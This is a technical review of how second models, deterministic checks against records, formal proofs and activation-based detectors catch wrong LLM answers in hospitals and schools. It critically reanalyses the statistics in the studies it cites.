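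Local data also go out of date. A school that calibrates its tutor in the autumn, when a class is studying fractions, has no guarantee for geometry in the spring. Difficulty may also vary within a narrow domain. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026), on software that extracts facts from medical documents, warns that some types of drug or report may be systematically harder than others.

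Mehrtens and colleagues also warn against using conformal prediction to choose which answers to trust. Some medical studies act only on cases where the method leaves a single possible diagnosis, but the guarantee does not cover that subset, or the non-empty answers in Chen and colleagues' experiments. For a layer that sends or withholds whole answers, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification with a separate guarantee that limits the error rate among released answers. This can require much more data. On the tissue slides, 10,000 calibration images supported higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did.

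## Using a second model to decide which expert answers to release

A hospital or school that has not marked hundreds of its own answers cannot set a conformal threshold, but it can have a second model examine each answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested a version in which the second model questions the first before deciding whether to release its answer. On a deliberately hard test, 41% of the released answers were wrong, though they were more accurate than the withheld ones.

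### How the two models exchange arguments

The design is based on interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover has to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. In these proofs, each round reduces the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. This guarantee does not hold for language models, because the generator can defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier can miss the flaw. Sedoc and colleagues therefore measure how well the exchange works.

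1. The generator picks an option in a multiple-choice question and explains why, including three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the generator defends that claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
4. If the verifier has not decided after 12 turns, the argument counts as rejected.

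An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the generator never changed it, since a change suggests that the generator's confidence was low. A verification layer would release the high-confidence answers and withhold the rest.

The questions included all 198 from GPQA Diamond, the science test that Ding used. The rest came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

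### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

In the run with the strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers. GPT-5.5 got 45.6% right overall. The layer would have released 52% of the answers, of which 59.0% were right and 41% were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Field | Released answers that were right | Withheld answers that were right |
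| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and medicine | 34 of 68 (50.0%) | 26 of 79 (32.9%) |
| Mathematics | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 8 of 29 (27.6%) |
| Humanities and social sciences | 26 of 42 (61.9%) | 14 of 37 (37.8%) |
| Computer science and AI | 24 of 35 (68.6%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Physics | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | 3 of 16 (18.8%) |
| Chemistry | 7 of 9 (77.8%) | 5 of 17 (29.4%) |
| Engineering | 5 of 16 (31.2%) | 5 of 9 (55.6%) |
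| Other | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 5 of 27 (18.5%) |
| All | 158 of 268 (59.0%) | 76 of 245 (31.0%) |

The verifier withheld 169 of the 279 wrong answers (61% recall) and 76 of the 234 right ones. Under the release rule, using it is better than releasing everything if a wrong answer does more than about 0.45 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm is more than about 1.4 times the benefit, releasing nothing is better. The verifier is therefore worth using only in a fairly narrow range. Medical advice would usually fall outside that range, and released answers in biology and medicine were as likely to be wrong as right.

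Engineering was the only field where released answers did worse than withheld ones. It had only 25 questions, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real problem.

These error rates do not apply to ordinary questions from patients or students, which are much easier. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, and a newer pair would probably get more of the same questions right.

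A stronger generator needs a verifier with enough knowledge to check its answers. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 checked, 41.4% of released answers were correct, only 4.3 percentage points more than of withheld answers. When Sonnet 4.6 answered and the still smaller Haiku 4.5 checked, only 15.2% of released answers were correct, compared with 22.3% of withheld ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims when it had a little relevant knowledge and accepted them when it had too little to assess them.

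The paper also says that this collapse is a warning sign users could see without an answer key. This is wrong because comparing the accuracy of released and withheld answers requires knowing which ones are right. A hospital using the Haiku verifier would see only that it accepted 31% of the answers, and might be reassured by how strict that seems.

### Comparison with repeated sampling

The results on GPQA Diamond were much better. With Sonnet 4.6 answering and Haiku 4.5 checking, the layer released 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right. A simpler method, asking Sonnet the same question eight times and releasing only unanimous answers, did better still. It released 72% of the answers, and 91.5% of those were right. The exchange of arguments needed only about three model calls per question instead of eight. The paper's appendix gives different figures for the Sonnet runs, so the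 size of the difference is uncertain. Repeated sampling is ahead there too, although the model seems to have had extra time to reason.

Agreement between samples was much less reliable when Ding tested GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark. But Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model, and requiring all eight samples to agree is stricter than Ding's 80% threshold.

The two checks also catch different errors, so combining them can help. Sonnet's eight samples were unanimous on 142 questions, and 12 of those answers were wrong. A stricter Haiku verifier, told to challenge by default, accepted 107 of the 142 answers, and four of those were wrong. Adding the verifier stopped eight errors but also withheld 27 right answers, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

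Verification withholds many more good answers when the generator is very accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.4% of the GPQA questions right, making only 11 errors. With Flash-Lite, a small Google model, as the verifier, eight of those errors were stopped, but 78 right answers were withheld. Using GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier, with up to six attempts per question, raised coverage from 57% to 75% at the same released error rate of 2.7%, but took about 29 model calls per question.

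### Combining several verifiers into one probability

The verifier in these experiments gives a verdict, whereas the release rule needs a probability. Weaver, the system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built from 33 weak verifiers, calculates one. It first turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(correct | votes) = π × A / (π × A + (1 − π) × B).

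Here π is the share of answers that are correct before any check. A is the probability of the observed votes if the answer is correct, which Weaver calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the individual votes. B is the probability of the same votes if the answer is wrong, calculated the same way.

Suppose 70% of a generator's answers are correct, and each of two verifiers accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If both accept an answer, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567 for the correct case and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for the wrong one. The probability that the answer is correct is therefore 0.567 / (0.567 + 0.027), or 95.5%.

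| Votes | Correct answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Probability correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 567 | 27 | 95.5% |
| One accepts, one rejects | 126 | 126 | 50% |
| Both reject | 7 | 147 | 4.5% |

These figures assume that the two verifiers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that when one verifier accepts a wrong answer, the other also accepts it 70% of the time. Each verifier is as accurate as before, but both now accept 63 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 27. If they still both accept 567 correct ones, an answer they both accept has a 90% chance of being correct, while the formula still gives 95.5%. With a threshold of 0.95, which suits a case where the harm of releasing a wrong answer is 19 times the benefit b of releasing a correct one, the layer would release these answers at an average loss of 1.0b each.

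Adding verifiers makes the overconfidence worse. If nine verifiers with these accuracies all accept, the formula gives 99.998%. But if all nine always vote the same way, the true figure is 87.5%, the same as for one verifier.

Shared errors also distort the accuracy estimates used in the formula. Weaver derives these mostly without labels, from how often pairs of verifiers agree. If their errors are independent, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both tend to be right. If they make the same mistakes, the method counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy too.

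Weaver still works well for its original purpose, choosing among 100 candidate answers. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, it picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote and 68.4% for taking the first candidate. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models reached only 69.1%, so Weaver's weighting matters a lot. Removing verifiers that accepted or rejected almost everything also helped, raising the result on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%.

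Overconfidence does less harm in that task because it only requires ranking. But for about 8% of the questions, none of the 100 candidates was right, and Weaver returned one anyway. To withhold such answers, a hospital would first have to check Weaver's probabilities against answers that people had marked.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Independence is a poor assumption for the errors of current language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where it would give 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, but the overlap was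 greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The same researchers then used one model's answers to grade other models' answers. This judge underrated stronger models. It overrated weaker ones because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A study that uses a language model to count the errors left after filtering can therefore undercount them.

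Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven companies labelled pairs of sentences for entailment, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the number above about 2.6.

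All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had voted independently. The panel as a whole was right on 72.0% of all the pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. The correct verdict was the one most of 100 people had chosen. People disagreed on many pairs, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes, 2.0, on a different task in which the models chose the better of two responses.

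Even in a very large pool, all the models can fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models, including GPT-5.5, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, about twice the rate expected even after allowing for the correlation between pairs of models. The best models do well on this problem set, so errors in the answer key or the marking could explain some of the 17.

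For a verification layer, the most relevant overlap is how often two models accept the same false statement. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Compared with what independent errors would predict, both models accepted the same false statement 3.3 times as often for stock prices, 2.3 times for basketball scores and 1.4 times for lottery numbers. The two verifiers in the worked example also overlapped by a factor of 2.3, so the example is fairly realistic. In the cardiology audit, too, the second judge repeated nearly half of the first verifier's apparent mistakes.

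Using a verifier from a different model family reduces the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 13.4 percentage points. In the paper's tests, models gained most from a verifier in another family and least when they checked their own answers, as EduGuard's generator did. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

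Models that reason before they answer gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1–2% of those from older models. A hospital that uses a reasoning model should therefore try checking its answers with another company's model before paying for a second pass by the same one.

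### Whether checking is easier than answering

A verifier can be useful even if it could not have answered the question itself. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes small models that learned to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The best model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99% accuracy but could not produce a single valid route. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested a small trained verifier on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. It picked a right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote. However, ordinary code could check either puzzle perfectly, so these results do not show that a language model can check a diagnosis.

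*Hard2Verify* (2025) comes closer to expert work. Three leading models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. All three judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would get the same score for judging as for writing, so the result is encouraging, but it shows only that the models did better than accepting everything, not that they could reliably find the errors.

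Models may be only slightly better at judging facts than at recalling them. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 recalled 45% of the facts they asked for but judged 73% of statements about those facts correctly. The largest Gemini 3 model scored 65% and 83%. However, guessing gets half of yes-or-no judgements right. If the models knew some of the facts and guessed on the rest, their judgement scores would mean that they knew 46% and 66% of the facts, each only one percentage point more than they recalled.

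That calculation is crude, and it averages over facts the models knew very well and facts they hardly knew. Checking had an advantage over answering for facts they knew moderately well. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. The same correction for guessing gives 68% for checking, well above the 50% for answering. But Davidson and colleagues made the false scores by changing the true ones at random. A generator's mistakes are probably more plausible, so a verifier would catch fewer of them.

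Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers brought larger gains in mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are similar. Released answers were more accurate than withheld ones by 49 percentage points in mathematics but only 17 in biology and medicine. A tutoring company can therefore expect more benefit from a second model than a hospital can, at least when neither the answering model nor the verifier has documents to consult.

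A verifier that relies on memory also has trouble when facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained open models on invented facts, then on revised versions. When asked a question, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted both the old and new answers as true. If the same happens with clinical guidelines, a verifier could approve both this year's dose and the one it replaced, unless the system gives it the current text.

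## Checks against records and rules in decision support

A second model that relies on what it learned in training can approve an outdated dose. Decision support systems can often check an output against a more reliable source, such as the patient's record for a hospital summary or the lender's policy for a loan offer. If the summary gives a blood test result as 1.2 and the record has 2.1, a few lines of code can find the mismatch without estimating a probability. Such a check is deterministic, which means it applies a fixed rule and always gives the same result for the same input.

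Three recent studies tested verifiers that compare medical documents with records or case files, and two of them used deterministic checks. All three measured how well the verifier detects errors, but not whether fewer errors reached the people who rely on the documents.

### Numerical and logical tests on hospital summaries

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a verifier for summaries of hospital stays that does not use a large language model. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained further on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive care records. The verifier splits both the summary and the record into claims. For each claim in the summary, it finds the most similar claim in the record and puts the pair through several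 tests:

- Values and units must match. A creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.2 fails if the record has 2.1.
- The summary must not deny what the record asserts. "Antibiotics were not prescribed" fails if the patient had them for three days.
- Events must come in the same order. A fever cannot have "resolved before discharge" if it lasted until discharge.
- Incompatible states, such as being intubated and breathing room air unaided, cannot hold at the same time.
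- Some facts require others. A summary that mentions pneumonia should also mention antibiotics.

A claim that fails any test counts as unsupported. The verifier also looks for important facts in the record that the summary leaves out.

The evaluation covered 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. The headline figures, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, are easy to misread because they describe the claims that the verifier approved, not the errors it caught. The record supported 89% of the approved claims, and the verifier approved 82% of all supported claims. The full breakdown follows from the paper's other figures:

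| | Verifier approved | Verifier flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported by the record | 2,340 | 502 |
| Not supported by the record | 288 | 656 |

The verifier therefore detected errors with 69% recall and 57% precision. A doctor reading an average summary would see about eleven flags, five of them false, and would get no warning about three unsupported claims.

Deleting every flagged claim would cut the share of unsupported claims from 25% to 11%, but it would also remove 18% of the supported ones. Zeba and colleagues did not try this. Their verifier only labels claims, and they leave correction to future work.

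A base rate of 25% is very high. At 5%, only about 17% of the same verifier's flags would be right.

The paper presents the verifier's accuracy of 79.1% as a new record, just ahead of 78.6% for an earlier system built on Anthropic's Claude 2. But approving every claim would have scored 75.1%. The earlier system's figure also seems to come from a different set of claims, so a lead of half a point means very little. The labels may also be biased towards the new verifier because, as the paper describes it, a clinician reviewed the verifier's verdicts, and it is easy to go along with a verdict one has already seen.

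### A language model that reads the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to check text against a patient's record. The model splits the text into claims, a search retrieves up to 50 facts from the record for each claim, and the model labels the claim supported, not supported or not addressed. The same model had written the AI summaries in the test, so it was checking its own output.

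The Stanford team tested VeriFact on AI-written and doctor-written accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, also from MIMIC-III. Three physicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours. The majority label counted as correct, and further physicians settled the cases in which all three disagreed. Anyone who completes the access requirements can test another verifier on the same labels, which are available as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

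The team scored the same texts both claim by claim and sentence by sentence. For the AI-written texts, the results were:

| Unit | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

VeriFact and the clinicians score practically the same on claims. The abstract suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for claims.

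Even within a row, the comparison favours VeriFact, because it is compared with the clinicians' majority while the clinicians are compared with each other. A clinician agrees with the majority more often than with any one colleague. When two clinicians outvote a third, two of the three match the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. If every disagreement was two against one, the average clinician matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of claims. These figures slightly overstate the clinicians' performance, since each one's own vote helps to form the majority. VeriFact is probably about as good as one clinician on sentences and a little worse on claims, which is still impressive for an open model from 2024.

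Agreement was much lower, at 34%, on AI-written claims that at least one clinician had marked as not supported. A two-against-one split gives 33%, so all three clinicians can rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported. Any figure for the share of errors that VeriFact catches therefore depends heavily on which clinicians define the errors.

VeriFact's results also depend on how many facts it retrieves. Its best agreement with the final labels rose from 70.9% with five facts per claim to 88.8% with 50, and the trend suggested that more facts would raise it further.

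VeriFact would have limits even with a perfect search. It treats everything in the record as true, including an old misdiagnosis copied from note to note, and it cannot detect omissions. It also did worse on doctor-written texts, whose writers knew things that were not in the available notes. Agreement on claims from these texts was only 79.2%, even with the two negative labels merged. A doctor who improves an AI draft by adding what the patient said at the bedside may therefore trigger more flags.

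Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use the scores to reject or revise a draft before a clinician sees it. They did not test this, so their study also measured only detection.

### Exact checks for numbers and similarity scores for prose

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system for writing reports on damaged medical devices. It uses a different check for each type of content. Sigloch and Benzmüller developed it with a German expert witness who writes such reports for insurers and courts. The system runs entirely on a local computer because the case files are confidential.

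The system runs the first check before generating any text. To write about the damage, the generator needs either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the system does not call the generator, which might otherwise invent a serial number.

After generation, the system extracts dates, numbers and identifiers from the report and compares them with the case file. In the paper's example, the file contains the identifier BF-1HTJ0 and the report has BF-1HTJO, with a letter O in place of the final zero. The exact check flags the mismatch, but it accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 because both are the same date in different formats.

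Free text has no single correct form, so the system scores how similar each sentence is to the source, using shared words and a numerical representation of meaning. This is much weaker than checking whether the source supports the sentence. "The pump failed after cleaning" and "the pump failed before cleaning" are nearly identical by most such measures, but they could lead an insurer to opposite conclusions about who should pay.

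Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors in reports and removed information from others, with 100 test runs for each type of check.

| Content | Check | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Exact comparison | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Sentences | Similarity score | 72% | 65% |

The gap between 83% and 72% is smaller than expected given how much the methods differ. If each run contained one planted error, chance could almost explain the gap. The tests included correct statements as controls, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Its detection rates alone are not enough to judge whether the checks are practical, because a check that flagged every statement would catch 100% of the errors.

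The expert also wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. Total working time fell by 30%, although the final review took twice as long. The comparison covered the whole system, including the generator, so it cannot isolate the effect of the checks. The study did not count errors in the finished reports. Like the other two, it measured detection, and most of the errors it used were artificial.

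### What a fixed rule can confirm

One of VeriFact's examples shows why a deterministic check is attractive. The claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The record mentioned the mix-up but attributed the confusion to an infection. The model correctly labelled the claim "not supported" when the seven retrieved facts were sorted by relevance, but labelled it "supported" when the same facts were sorted by date. A fixed rule can give the same result whatever the order of the facts, and it can report which test a claim failed. It also avoids the risk that a second language model may repeat the generator's errors.

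A check that always gives the same verdict on the same input can still be wrong. Before code can compare two numbers, the system has to find them and decide that they refer to the same measurement. If a patient's creatinine was 2.1 on Monday and 1.2 on Friday, comparing the summary with the wrong day's value produces a false flag or approves an error. Zeba and colleagues use a neural network to pick the matching entry, so their verifier is deterministic only in the sense that it repeats the same choice. HAIMEDA's exact comparison missed 17% of the invented values, most likely because its search patterns did not recognise all of them.

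The rule may also be the wrong one for the patient. MDCalc, a company that publishes medical calculators, describes a junior doctor who wants to send a 65-year-old man home after a head injury because the Canadian CT Head Rule "says he's negative". The rule calls for a scan from the age of 65, and a simple program would catch that mistake. However, the rule does not apply to patients on blood thinners, because the researchers who developed it excluded them. If the man were 50 and took a blood thinner, the same program could correctly find that he meets none of the rule's criteria for a scan, even though the rule does not apply to him. The program can catch this only if someone has programmed in the exclusion and the medication list is complete.

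Zeba and colleagues' pneumonia test has the same weakness. It could flag an accurate summary for a patient with viral pneumonia who rightly received no antibiotics.

More ambitious systems translate a whole policy into formal logic and try to prove that an answer complies with it. People can review the policy's translation once, before anyone uses the system. Each question and answer must also be translated, usually by a language model, and nobody reviews those translations. If the system mistranslates 3% of answers and can prove that half of the mistranslated versions comply, up to 15 answers in 1,000 could be wrong despite a flawless proof. The probability of error may be low, but someone still has to measure it, whereas a statistical guarantee states the error rate it permits.

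### What companies claim

Amazon sells such a service, called automated reasoning checks. *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a post by four Amazon employees, describes a chatbot that offers a mortgage with 8% down when the lender's policy requires 20%. According to the post, the service would catch the error, identify the broken rule and suggest the correct figure for a rewrite. The post contrasts this with a model's 95% confidence, and says that with a proof "there is no confidence interval". This is true of the proof itself, but the translations it depends on are uncertain. The post gives no test results.

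Buliani and colleagues also argue against manual review because checking 10% of conversations leaves 90% unchecked. That is a fair criticism of manual review as a way to stop individual errors, but a company would still need people to grade a sample of conversations to find out how often the translation goes wrong.

Pramaana Labs, a start-up that raised $27 million in June 2026, applies the same idea to tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance. Its system rewrites a field's rules in Lean and releases only answers it can prove. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), the company says it has not yet produced a confidently wrong verified answer. The article does not report how many answers that claim is based on. If it were 300, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The article also does not report what share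 of questions the system answers.

Tax looks like a better fit for this approach than diagnosis. Tax law consists largely of rules with definite conditions, and SiliconANGLE mentions that Catala, a French project, has already turned parts of France's tax and benefit rules into working code. Clinical guidelines often state only that a doctor "should consider" a treatment, so there is much less that a checker can prove.

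Another start-up, Probably, checks answers to questions about a dataset. A small model drafts an answer, and a deterministic validator compares it with the data and rejects anything that does not match. The product is at version 0.1. The company is aiming for 99.99% accuracy, which The Next Web's *This a16z-backed startup says the fix for AI errors is a weaker model* calls "still a goal, not a result". To demonstrate that accuracy with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 graded answers with no errors.

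An answer can also match the data without answering the intended question. If a hospital manager asks for the readmission rate, meaning the 30-day rate, and the model calculates the 90-day rate, the number can agree with the data and still mislead the manager. Probably says its approach could extend to medical work. The Next Web points out that this kind of validator needs a hard ground truth, which a dataset provides but open-ended writing does not.

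MDCalc's CrossCover sits between clinicians and the AI tools they use. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes how it removes identifying patient data from questions and then compares the AI's answers with established medical evidence. Yesil, a physician, cautions that the result depends entirely on the quality of the underlying databases, and that accurate checks do not guarantee better patient outcomes. CrossCover was new in November 2026 and does not appear to have a published accuracy test yet.

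Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, found that its dose verification tool outperformed general-purpose AI models. The company ran the comparison itself, and giving correct doses is a different task from checking a chatbot's doses. A hospital that wants to use the tool as a verifier would need to know how many wrong doses it stops and how many correct ones it flags.

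## Tests of whether a verifier works in a domain it was not built for

A hospital that buys a dose checker, or a school that buys a tutor with a built-in verifier, usually gets a verifier that someone else tuned on other data. Its new setting may differ in the subject of the questions, the model that generates the answers, and the share of answers that are wrong. These differences often occur together, but they cause different problems and need different remedies.

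### A new subject

The most pessimistic result is in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), which tested detectors that read a generator's internal activations. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a certain type of neuron in a language model can predict whether it will get a trivia question wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi asked whether such neurons also predict errors in other domains. They gave up to 1,000 questions from each of six domains to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the output. For each domain, they trained a simple classifier to predict errors from a small selection of neurons, then tested it on all six.

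The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
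| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, but their domains also involve different tasks. In finance, the model labels the sentiment of a news sentence, and in code, it decides whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong sentiment label is hardly the kind of hallucination that matters to a hospital, and a detector moved from trivia to sentiment must handle a new kind of answer as well as a new subject.

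Verifiers transfer best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to structured reasoning in both domains. Both are also tested with multiple-choice questions, which explains the result at least as well.

Some detectors did much worse than chance. For one model, Nemotron-4B, the code detector had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually ranked right and wrong answers in the wrong order. The same detector reached only 0.56 on code, so it can't have learned much about coding errors. It may have learned which of two possible answers the model gave. If the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" answers on code and mostly "no" answers on morality, the ranking would reverse. Some of the extreme values may also be noise, because the smallest test sets had only 26 answers.

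Without code, the averages are 0.82 within a domain and 0.59 across domains, so code does not explain the whole gap. The detectors clearly failed to transfer, but the experiment cannot show how much of the failure came from the change in subject.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, because the task was question answering throughout. They trained detectors on three sets of general questions and applied them to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives the AUROC on BioASQ for an ordinary activation probe called SAPLMA, their own redesigned probe, and SINdex, a method related to semantic entropy that compares ten sampled answers and needs no training.

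| Generator | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Redesigned probe, trained on BioASQ | Redesigned probe, trained on general questions | SINdex, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

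So a change of subject can cost an ordinary probe most of its value even when the task stays the same. The redesigned probe loses only about 0.02. If a is the list of activations at the end of the answer and q is the list at the end of the question, it uses

a − (a·q / q·q) × q,

which removes the part of a that points in the same direction as q. Much of the difference between general and biomedical questions lies in that direction, so the remainder depends less on the subject.

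Yao and colleagues also built a version that keeps the question's activations. It did better than the other version when trained on BioASQ (0.81 to 0.86) but worse when trained on general questions (0.65 to 0.74). This fits a pattern in *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, in which more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but less able to transfer to new data.

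The last column matters most to a hospital with no labelled answers. SINdex beat the transferred probe for all four generators, but it needs ten samples per question. The probe adds less than 2% overhead to generating an answer, so it still makes sense where ten samples would be too slow.

### Detectors that had learned to recognise the task

A detector can score well on a mixed benchmark even if it is not very good at finding errors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, a leading activation-based detector. ReDeEP's reputation rested partly on its results on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models answer questions, write summaries or turn structured data into prose. On Llama-2-7B's responses, two versions of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.746.

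The researchers compared SAPLMA with a rule that flags all data-to-prose responses and accepts all others, regardless of their content. The rule scored 0.712, slightly better than SAPLMA's 0.704.

In the paper's test set, which has 150 responses per task, 123 data-to-prose responses contained a hallucination, compared with 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. A rule that rejects every data-to-prose response and accepts the rest therefore catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and accepts 197 of the 224 without hallucinations (88%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of those two percentages, or 0.71.

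Within single tasks, the token-level version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summarization and 0.40 on data-to-text generation, so most of its apparent performance came from distinguishing between tasks. It scored 0.52 on SQuAD, a separate reading comprehension dataset. A linear probe's score fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD.

The paper also reports near-random results when detectors trained on one RAGTruth task were tested on another. But the linear probe reached only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on, so its performance had little room to fall. It would help buyers to see a detector's results within one task before considering how well it transfers.

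A detector that works within a subject can also perform worse when subjects are mixed. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025), one score based on the spread of a model's activations detected wrong numbers with an AUROC of 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. When the three subjects were mixed, the AUROC was 0.57. The score's usual level differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold could suit all three.

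Yeats and colleagues corrected this by replacing the number in each answer with six nearby numbers and scoring every version. They then measured how many standard deviations the original score lay from the average of the other six. On the mixed set, this raised the AUROC of their three scores to between 0.89 and 0.96 for the smallest errors.

None of the uncorrected scores did that well on the same errors even within a single subject, so the correction must do more than put the subjects on a common scale. Comparing a number with its neighbours probably shows which is most plausible under the model. The method might work for a dose, which a program can find and vary, but it would not work for an explanation of a student's bug.

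### A new generator

A change of generator affects activation-based detectors much less. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They built one for each of five open models and tested it on the other models' answers. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the detector's own model. Because the detector's own model reads the finished text, the method also works when the generator is a closed commercial model.

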